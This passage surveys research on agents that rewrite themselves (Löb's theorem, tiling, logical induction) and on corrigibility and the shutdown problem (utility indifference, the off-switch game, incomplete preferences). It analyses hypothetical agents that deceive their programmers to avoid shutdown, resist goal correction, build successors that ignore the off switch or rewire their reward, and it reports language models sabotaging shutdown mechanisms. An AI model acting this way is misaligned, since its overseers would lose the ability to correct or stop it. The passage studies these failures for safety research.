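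The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. This is because every percept has a positive probability in this model, so switching to a policy that did worse after any percept would lower the expected total utility, and an optimal agent would have kept the better policy. Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The main theorem also covers agents that break ties in any way.

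Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological". Such an agent compares policies by the expected utility of everything each one would do, so the theorem assumes it already has the predictions that are hard to make when the successor is smarter than the agent. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions change its program and how, and that no change affects its beliefs. It covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches. It does not rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report wins, since that leaves the utility function unchanged.

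A realistic agent can also keep or change parts of its program against its designers' wishes. It would resist their attempts to correct a badly stated goal. If they had made it explore more than it calculates is best, to compensate for a bad prior, it might remove the extra exploration because it estimates that this exploration lowers expected utility.

### Successors that are too clever to simulate

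If an agent could work out everything its successor would do, it would already be as capable as the successor. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. The designers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves against the world champion, or they could have beaten him themselves, but they had good general reasons to expect that the moves would be strong. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a more intelligent agent. An agent tiles if it can approve successors that have the same goals and the same kind of reasoning, and that can approve successors in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor.

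Even with unlimited computing power, an agent that checks possible successors by simulating them exactly could approve only those smaller than itself, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement. The simulation needs room for the successor's whole memory and some more for bookkeeping. If the bookkeeping takes 1%, an agent with 1,000 gigabytes can check a successor with about 990, and after a hundred generations the latest one has about 366. A larger computer for the first agent doesn't help, because each successor must still be smaller than the agent that checks it.

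### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent therefore needs a general argument that its successor's actions will be good, whatever they turn out to be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that demand a proof. A proof is a stricter standard than people hold each other to, but even a small risk of error adds up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites. Soares and Fallenstein add that people already use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

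Suppose the agent does an action *b* only if it has proved S(b), the statement that *b* is safe. It looks for proofs in a formal system T, such as ordinary arithmetic, which can describe programs and proofs because numbers can encode both. Write □X for "T contains a proof of X". The agent is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same system, and it needs to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can reason as follows:

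1. The successor's program shows that it does *b* only after finding a proof that *b* is safe. So if it does *b*, then □S(b).
2. If T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe. In symbols, □S(b) → S(b).
3. So if the successor does *b*, then *b* is safe.

Step 2 looks harmless, since the agent already relies on T for everything it does. But the agent needs a proof of step 2 inside T, for every action the successor might take. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about such statements:

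$$\text{If } T\vdash(\Box X\to X),\ \text{ then } T\vdash X$$

If T proves that X is true whenever T can prove X, then T proves X. Let X be "opening every gate of the dam during a flood is safe". If T proves that this action is safe whenever T can prove it safe, then T proves that the action is safe. If T proves the same thing for every action, it proves that every action is safe, and the agent's rule no longer forbids anything.

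Löb's proof needs three facts about T. If T proves something, it can also prove that it does. T knows that proofs combine in the usual way, so that proofs of "if X then Y" and of X give a proof of Y. And T can prove the first fact about itself, which in symbols is □X → □□X. The proof also uses a sentence L that refers to itself and says "if T proves L, then X". Assume that T proves □X → X. The system can then reason like this:

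1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves what L says, so □(□L → X).
2. T also proves that it proves L, so □□L.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of X, so □X.
4. By the assumption, X is true. This shows, without supposing anything, that if T proves L, then X.
5. But that is exactly what L says, so T has now proved L.
6. T can therefore prove □L, and with step 4 it proves X.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If X is "0 = 1", then □X → X means that T never proves a contradiction, and Löb's theorem implies that a system that proves this about itself also proves that 0 = 1. Soares and Fallenstein call the resulting difficulty for agents the Löbian obstacle. An agent cannot infer that its successor's reasoning is sound from its similarity to the agent's own reasoning.

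### What more computing power changes

A faster search finds existing proofs sooner, but the proof that the agent needs may not exist. To trust a successor that reasons in the same theory T, the agent must prove in T that if T proves an action *b* is safe, then *b* is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this if and only if T proves that *b* is safe. So the agent can rely on its successor's proof that *b* is safe only if it could have proved this itself.

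Suppose the successor considers only proofs up to 1,000 bits long. There are about 10^301 strings that long or shorter, and a big enough computer could check them all. For any action, the agent would either find a proof that the action is safe or establish that no proof that short exists. In both cases it could prove that the successor will not be misled about that action. Unlimited computing power removes the obstacle here, but the agent has done all the successor's work in advance, as it would in a simulation.

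A hypercomputer that can tell whether any ordinary program halts does somewhat better, because it could find out whether a search for a contradiction in T would ever succeed. If T has no contradictions, any proof in T that an ordinary program never does a certain thing is correct. (If the program did do it, tracing the program's steps would give a proof of that in T, contradicting the first proof.) So if safety can be stated as a claim that a program never does a certain thing, an agent with a hypercomputer could trust an ordinary successor that uses T.

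The agent could not trust a successor with the same hypercomputer in this way, because the hypercomputer can't determine in general whether a program that consults it ever halts. Adding all of the hypercomputer's answers to T as new axioms gives a stronger system, but that system still has the three properties that Löb's proof requires, so the agent could again vouch only for something weaker than itself.

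### What the logical repairs give up

One repair gives each agent a stronger proof system than its successor, though the successor may be faster and better at choosing plans. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be arithmetic plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. After a hundred rewrites, the latest version uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor in the same way.

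MIRI's researchers also found an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next. System *n* has the axiom that everything the next system proves is true, unless *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, as mathematicians believe, no number encodes such a proof, so the exception never applies. Each system can check its own number and so trust its immediate successor, but it cannot prove that the whole sequence is sound. It is also strange for a machine's trust in its successors to depend on whether a number encodes a contradiction in set theory.

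A simpler response is for the designers to let the agent approve any successor that it can prove will act only on proofs of safety in T. The agent can check this by reading the successor's program. If T is sound, every agent in the sequence will then act safely. However, the designers have to vouch for T's soundness themselves, and no successor can adopt a better proof system.

This rule also works less well for goals that require something to happen. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, and it can press the button itself or build a successor with the same instructions. Building a successor satisfies the rule, and each successor can do the same, so the button may never be pressed. Yudkowsky called a version of this the procrastination paradox, in which each agent is so confident in the next that it sees no need to act. A deadline prevents this, because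 the last agent before the deadline cannot pass the job on. An agent therefore needs to trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it leaves everything to them.

Fallenstein and Soares defended this line of work in a 2015 paper on Vingean reflection. They thought real machines were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. But the usual theory of expected utility requires an agent to calculate everything its successor would do, and they considered proof-based agents the best available formal model of an agent that cannot predict its successor in such detail.

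### Probabilities in place of proofs

Real systems will presumably act on probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the obstacle comes from formal logic. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Löb's proof includes a step that combines two proved statements to reach a proved conclusion. If each statement is only 99% probable, the probability that both are true is guaranteed to be only 98%, so the reasoning weakens as the proof proceeds. Soares and Fallenstein were less optimistic, and noted that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

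A probabilistic system that must know its own beliefs exactly runs into a problem of self-reference. Consider the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability less than 1". If the system gave it a probability of 0.9 and knew this exactly, it would know that the sentence was true and should give it a probability of 1, which would make the sentence false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz avoided this in 2013 by letting the system know its own probabilities to any accuracy short of perfect. The system then gives the sentence a probability of 1 while believing that this probability is very slightly less than 1. The error is too small to matter, but no feasible computer could run the method.

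Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is a method that a large enough ordinary computer could run. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements, and it sets the prices so that no program with a reasonable running time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If a system using this method kept overrating its own later opinions, such a program could exploit the habit for unlimited profit, so in the long run the system learns to trust those opinions about as much as they deserve. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, then under that supposition it now gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more. It also comes to expect that its axioms will not produce a contradiction within any computable length of time, although it cannot prove that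 they never will.

This is close to the trust the proof-based agent lacked, and it puts part of the problem in Soares's first class. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can say in advance how long that is. Early on, the probabilities that logical induction assigns can be almost anything. And because it is a theory of belief, it does not specify which successor an agent should build.

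### Agents that predict their equals

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano took another approach in 2015, using an imaginary machine called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above *p*, even if that program consults the oracle itself. When the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so a random answer is correct. Consistent answers exist for all programs at once, which is guaranteed by the same kind of mathematics that guarantees an equilibrium in games with random strategies.

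A reflective oracle is a hypercomputer, so a computer can't run one exactly but can produce a series of guesses that approaches one. With a reflective oracle, an agent like AIXI can operate in a world that contains other agents like itself. The original AIXI cannot, because its mixture contains only computable programs, none of which is as powerful as AIXI. In 2025 Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor used the idea to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face, so each player can give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues have agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent can treat its own behaviour as evidence about others that run similar programs,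 which makes new forms of cooperation possible.

These results go further than the halting hypercomputer because they let an agent reason consistently about its equals. They are less informative about successors smarter than the agent, because an agent with a reflective oracle can query the probability of each of its successor's actions and so never has to trust a decision it cannot predict.

### Trusting a decision before making it

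*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also considers successors whose decisions are unknown, but with agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two agents can be the same machine at different times.

An agent may want to rewrite itself even when its goals stay fixed, because its way of making decisions serves those goals badly. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. But an agent that considers only its current situation will refuse to pay once the coin lands heads, because paying then would only lose it $10. So before the flip, it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that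 pays. An agent that follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory doesn't need this rewrite, because it already chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

In one version of Dai's theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, specifying its response to everything it might observe. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that only outward behaviour affects the results, and for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. They find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent settles all its decisions in a single calculation, leaving no later decisions for it to trust.

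Another version chooses one response at a time, so it fits the Vingean principle better, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If the agent believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it will choose red now, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent with this weakness has a good reason to rewrite itself.

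Their strongest theorem is that this second kind of agent has no strict preference for modifying itself if it satisfies five assumptions. These rule out coordination failures and allow each modification to change only one response, without triggering further modifications. The agent must also know that it will follow its decision theory, but it need not know which action the theory will pick. The most demanding assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", requires the agent not to underestimate how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

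The paradox disappears when the agent stops demanding proof, but the agent still needs a justified estimate of how good a decision will be before anyone has made it. To the extent that Löb's theorem expresses this need in terms of proofs, the obstacle is more than an artefact of logic. Demski and colleagues call their results preliminary sketches. They hoped to justify the assumption with a theory, based on logical induction, of agents that have limited time to think. Logical induction's poor early prices are a serious problem for this plan, because an updateless agent keeps acting on the beliefs it started with.

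A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption to allow the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. No self-modification then looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. If the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the results, the average error shrinks to zero under some further conditions.

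A guarantee about the average is weak when one mistake can be permanent. An agent that made a bad rewrite at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on would have made seven by step 1,000,000. That is an error rate of 0.0007%, and it keeps falling, but the first bad rewrite might already have destroyed the agent's goal. The follow-up can drop some of its conditions if the agent has to explore, but exploring is dangerous when the options include irreversible changes to itself. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent also cannot learn how good a permanent change is by observing its consequences, because at any finite time it has seen only some of them.

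### Keeping part of the program fixed

A more practical approach is to restrict self-modification. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes SEA, a system whose base model never changes. SEA can modify only the software around the model and a small component that steers the model. Each modification has to pass a statistical test, and the system keeps a record of the evidence. The tests share a fixed error budget. For example, a budget of 1% could allow a 0.5% risk of error for the first modification, 0.25% for the second, and half the previous risk for each one after that, so that the total stays below 1% however many modifications there are.

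This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the system never has to approve a replacement for its own checker. Its designers vouch for the checker, as they would for T in the proof-based version. However, this limits how much the system can improve, since the tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model can already produce. The guarantee also depends on what the tests measure. If a modification does well on the tests but badly at the task people cared about, the system will accept it and still be within its error budget.

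## Accepting correction and shutdown

A machine may keep the same goal every time it rewrites itself, but that goal may still be wrong. The programmers may have stated it badly or linked it to the wrong things, and they would then want to stop the machine and fix it. They can do this with any program today, but a machine that protects its goal has a reason to resist, and a capable one might succeed.

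*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible machine as one that tolerates or assists many kinds of outside correction. At a minimum, it lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and builds only machines that are corrigible too. The paper describes failure to produce such agents as sufficient reason to give up on a project. Soares and Fallenstein had already argued that nobody could safely delegate this problem to an AI, because an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers would still have that reason while working on the problem.

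*Corrigibility* studies a small version, the shutdown problem. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down if somebody presses its shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
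4. It builds subsystems and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Shutdown becomes difficult when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, persuading people not to press it, or building new agents that have no button. A simple program with an off switch doesn't cause this trouble because it never considers the switch. The agents in *Corrigibility* calculate every expected value exactly, so their failures do not come from a lack of computing power.

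### Why a fixed goal favours an unpressed button

Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse, and its utility is the number of tonnes of tomatoes it grows this season. It will grow ten tonnes if it keeps running and none if its programmers switch it off now. There is a 30% chance that they will switch it off, because they have noticed it using a dangerous pesticide. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by persuading them that the pesticide is harmless, but the effort would reduce its harvest from ten tonnes to nine if it keeps running.

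| First action | Chance of a press | Tonnes without a press | Tonnes after a press | Expected tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 30% | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Deceive them | 10% | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |

The agent deceives the programmers, although its utility function has no term for survival or the shutdown button. Telling it that they wanted safe tomatoes would not help, because its utility depends only on tonnes of tomatoes. With a bigger computer, the agent would reach the same decision sooner and might find a way to deceive them that takes fewer resources.

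Researchers disagree about how far this extends to other goals. Alex Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on leaves nine others within reach. If you shuffle the values of the ten outcomes at random, the best one is among the nine 90% of the time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can't infer much about how an agent will behave from what happens under most rearrangements of its values. It also argues that feasible technical solutions can counter the threat. The first objection seems right as a warning against predicting a machine's behaviour by counting possible goals, but it doesn't affect the greenhouse agent, whose one actual goal gives it a reason to resist.

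Tests of real systems provide more direct evidence. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in 2025 that several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when instructed to allow shutdown. In 2026 it reported similar behaviour from a model controlling a robot dog.

### Paying the agent to shut down

The programmers could subtract points for deception. Soares and colleagues expect this penalty to make the agent search for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. They think it unwise to build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search fails.

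Another option is to give the agent a reward worth *c* tonnes for shutting down after a press. In the greenhouse, the agent still does better by deceiving the programmers if *c* is below 5.5. If it can also raise the chance of a press to 50% by giving up one tonne, perhaps by spraying more pesticide in plain view, it will do so when *c* is above 12.5. Between those values, it does neither.

That range depends on how much the agent loses by manipulating. If either kind of manipulation loses it a tenth of a tonne, the safe range shrinks to between 9.55 and 10.25, and if manipulation loses it nothing, only a *c* of exactly 10 works. A better planner will probably find ways to manipulate that lose it less, so the programmers would have to set *c* more exactly for a more capable agent. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects, so an agent that starts out balanced will resist shutdown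 after it wins the lottery.

Rewarding an agent too much for being shut down may be more dangerous than rewarding it too little. If the agent can't reach its own shutdown button, it could deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless proposes giving AIs the final goal of being shut down. Such an AI would have less reason to gather power over a long period, and an attempt to reach its button could warn people about what it can do. The paper argues that the proposal can overcome the worry that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down.

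### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the payment to whatever the agent has done, so that a press never makes it better or worse off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives the shutdown utility U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_N\mid\text{no press};\,a\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[U_S\mid\text{press};\,a\right]$$

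The first term compensates the agent for everything it would have expected to achieve without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second term takes away what the agent expects to gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. Suppose that a clean shutdown scores 2. The table gives the correction for the agent's original two actions, and then for a choice between two kinds of harvesting machine:

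| First action | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Deceive them | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Build harvesters that obey the button | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Build harvesters that ignore the button | 10.1 | −100 | 110.1 | 10.1 |

To the agent, leaving the programmers alone is worth 10 and deceiving them is worth 9, whatever the chance that someone presses the button. It will therefore not give up even a gram of tomatoes to change that chance. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because its first action has already fixed the correction and only U_S depends on what it does next.

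Harvesters that keep running after a shutdown could be a disaster, and U_S assigns them −100. But the correction fully offsets this penalty, so the agent builds them to gain a tenth of a tonne. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will make this trade however small the gain and however large the damage. It will not give up even the slightest gain to keep its successors obedient, which violates the fourth requirement.

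The agent also behaves as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, and this can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only on heads, so the first term of the correction is 10, and the agent values the plan at 10 whichever way the coin lands. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that reasons this way would accept wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes. If its programmers tended to switch it off after news it considered very good, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

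They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the agent from managing the news. The harvesters looked harder to fix, because the method is based on compensating the agent. Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors but still makes the agent take bad gambles. Arbital's *Utility indifference* includes the missing property in its stated aim, which is that the AI should want to keep the switch and its effects even when it can modify itself.

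In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) claims to construct a safety layer that makes arbitrarily advanced utility maximisers corrigible. His agents have an incentive to protect the main parts of the layer, and he proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, an outside force may be strong enough to break the layer. This result is more positive than the one from 2015, but designers must still judge whether their own universe is hostile.

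A utility function for shutdown is also hard to write. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it dropped its controls at once, but if it has to dismantle the building first, part of the agent must keep running for days. Soares and colleagues assume this problem is already solved, and they admit the assumption is unrealistic.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

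*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that has a reason to value its off switch. The machine tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain exactly what that utility is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which. Acting straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, she allows the action when it is good and switches the machine off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting straight away. Because she switches it off only when the action is bad, the machine has no reason to resist.

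The gain shrinks as the machine becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A machine that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, so any chance of human error makes acting the better choice. Suppose the person decides wrongly 10% of the time. If the probability that the action is good is 0.6, waiting is still the best choice and is worth 5. At 0.95, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so the machine acts without waiting for her. With these payoffs, a machine that puts the probability above 0.5 waits only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. We sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool,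 which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

*The Off-Switch Game* models human error as Boltzmann noise, so mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of the machine's beliefs and the human's errors, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. If the machine treats a press of the off switch as a random event, like lightning, it gains nothing by allowing shutdown, since the press carries no information about the action.

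Designers could try to keep the machine permanently unsure what its customer wants, but this makes it less useful. A machine that ignores good evidence about its customer will often propose the wrong action, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows with the number of actions available. They also note that their game is limited because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. With another source, the machine might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

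### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's wiki entry *updated deference* describes an AI that defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. Such an AI could do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal without them. Yudkowsky regards this possibility as the main obstacle to using an AI's uncertainty about its goal to make it corrigible.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that considers only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to the off switch, so it drops the first theory. The right product scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0, so picking one of the two remaining products at random scores 0.5 on average, as does making half of each. Suppose people would score 0.6 on their own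 if the machine shut down. Shutting down is then better than guessing, but the machine can score 1 if it resists, asks people for their favourite colour and office supply, and makes that product.

All three of the machine's theories are wrong, since people want none of these things. The machine considers no other theories, so no answer can correct it. Its uncertainty about colour gives it a reason to ask for people's opinions, but doesn't make it accept being replaced.

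In the off-switch game, more computing power leaves the probability at 0.6 if the machine has already learned all it can from its observations, so the gain of 4 remains. New evidence about the person moves the probability towards 0 or 1, and the gain disappears. But a machine can work out, without more data, that it will get such evidence. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine will behave from the start much as it would after learning everything it expects to learn. More computing power could therefore make the machine start resisting earlier, while it still knows little about people.

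Making the goal impossible to learn doesn't help. A machine that expects no further evidence about the goal averages over its remaining theories of what the goal is and maximises that average, as it would a fixed utility function.

Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI and co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied to this argument. He works on assistance games, the wider class in which a machine tries to serve a person whose goal it has to infer. He said that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero, and that they should start from a broad prior. He added that if they narrowly missed, but the machine's final goal still secured 99.9% of the value people could have had, the result would probably be far better than people could manage alone. He also argued that resisting and continuing to observe is an action like any other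 in the game, so unless this plan is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine should announce it and wait.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops looking for evidence when the search is no longer worth the resources it takes, which can happen long before the machine is certain. He expects any rule that people can now write down to leave the machine far from human values at that point. If someone found the right rule, people would never need to switch the machine off, but it still would not let them do so.

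The disagreement is mostly about whether the machine can end up with a wrong idea of what people want that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% figure measures the value achieved, but designers control only the prior and the learning rule, and nobody knows how much value an error in those would lose. The off-switch result holds when the theories the machine considers include the true one. People need the switch most when the true theory is missing, and in that case the result gives little protection. Yudkowsky suggested looking for a machine that could believe its own reasoning would go wrong even after taking that belief into account. He compared this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a perfect predictor tells you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one.

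### Steering the answer

Waiting for a person's answer is also less safe if the machine can influence that answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what it should value, and it can ask which is right. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will act on the answer. Measured by the values that are correct after the answer, this is worth an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

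Now suppose the agent can predict the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If the options had been three cakes or one death, it would have schemed to get the answer.

To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action change the agent's expectation of which values are correct, even given some other fact. An agent that meets this condition treats an answer as evidence about something already settled, so it can't make deaths valuable by staying silent. The off-switch game meets the condition because the action's value to the person is fixed before anyone moves. If a designer instead programs the agent to treat whatever people say as correct, the agent has a reason to control what they say.

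### Preferences with gaps

Utility indifference requires an exact balance, which a small change can upset. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down now and growing 10 tonnes of crops. It prefers 10.1 tonnes to 10, so it must also prefer 10.1 tonnes to shutting down, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems about such difficulties in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his setting, in which an agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent others from pressing it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by working backwards from its last choice. He shows that such an agent acts on its preferences between the resulting prospects. It prevents the press if it thinks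 it can do more good by staying on, and causes one if it thinks it would do better switched off.

Other theorems of his show that if an agent distinguishes finely between outcomes and can compare any two of them, it will often prefer one state of the shutdown button to the other. The more the agent cares about the distant future, the more it will sacrifice now to get the state it prefers. None of the assumptions limits the agent's computing power, so the theorems hold however much it has.

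Thornley proposed dropping the assumption that the agent can compare any two outcomes. People's preferences often have gaps. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none when the law firm adds $100 to the salary. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would make them prefer law. Thornley's agent has a similar gap between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. When the shutdown time is the same, it prefers the outcome that does more for its goal.

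Suppose the greenhouse agent will have grown 4 tonnes if its programmers stop it in July and 10 tonnes if it runs until September. If it deceives them, it will have grown 3 or 9 tonnes instead. Deception loses a tonne in either case and only makes the agent more likely to run until September, which it doesn't prefer to stopping in July. The agent therefore won't deceive its programmers, provided it also follows a rule against accepting a loss to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Without that rule, its lack of preference would leave the choice open. It is also unclear whether the agent would build harvesters that stop when the shutdown button is pressed if ones that don't were cheaper.

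Thornley and colleagues tested the idea by training simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed the end of the run. The reward for coins shrank each time an agent repeated the same length of run, so the best strategy was to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible in the time available. The agents learned to do both, while agents with an ordinary reward nearly always chose the same length. Later work by the group extended the method to larger neural networks and a language model. The experiments show that training can produce the required pattern of choices, but they are weaker evidence of how an agent would behave if it understood its own shutdown and had much to gain by avoiding it.

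*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this line of work with assistance games. The person sends the machine a message containing both her preferences about tasks and an instruction to shut down or continue. The paper requires preferences about the task and about shutdown to be independent. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank another so completely that no amount of the second makes up for a loss of the first.

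### Ranked safety goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also ranks considerations. He first proves that no single reward signal can make an agent meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a certain class of problems. In these problems, the agent earns nothing once it shuts down, some catastrophes earn a positive reward by mistake, and the agent can rewire its reward to more than twice the normal maximum. The agent therefore earns more by rewiring its reward than by shutting down.

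He replaces the single reward with five separate utilities and gives the more important ones larger weights. The weights in this table are one set that can satisfy his conditions:

| What the utility rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a person's approval | −1 to 1 | 10 |
| Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| Saying only true things | −1 to 1 | 6 |
| Keeping other options open | −1 to 0 | 5 |
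| Doing the task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Acting without approval lowers the first utility from 1 to −1, a loss of 20 points. It could gain at most 12 points from truthfulness, 5 from keeping options open and 2 from the task, or 19 in total. It can't gain any from the switch, because waiting already gets the best score there. The agent therefore always waits. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the agent also keeps the switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible actions, and does the task as well as these requirements allow.

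The result holds whatever the person and the machine each know. By contrast, in the setting of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving the person more information can make an ordinary assistant less willing to wait. Nayebi's assistant avoids this problem because its first utility rewards waiting directly, which also makes the result less surprising. The third utility requires the assistant's statements to be true but doesn't require them to be complete, so the assistant could still mislead by choosing which truths to tell.

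Nayebi also proves that obedience and good results are logically independent, since an obedient machine can still produce bad results for a careless person. To guarantee that people are no worse off on average, he assumes that they press the off switch whenever the machine's action looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down does no harm on average.

His theorem for many rounds allows for errors in learning the utilities and in planning, but its conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the weight of each round relative to the one before. Every safety margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the five weights when the task utility runs from −1 to 1. One margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, because the three weights above it are larger. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8 and γ below 1/9, which means the agent hardly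 plans ahead. The bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply the error by about 1.1 billion, so the bound is of little use unless the learned utilities and the planning are almost perfect.

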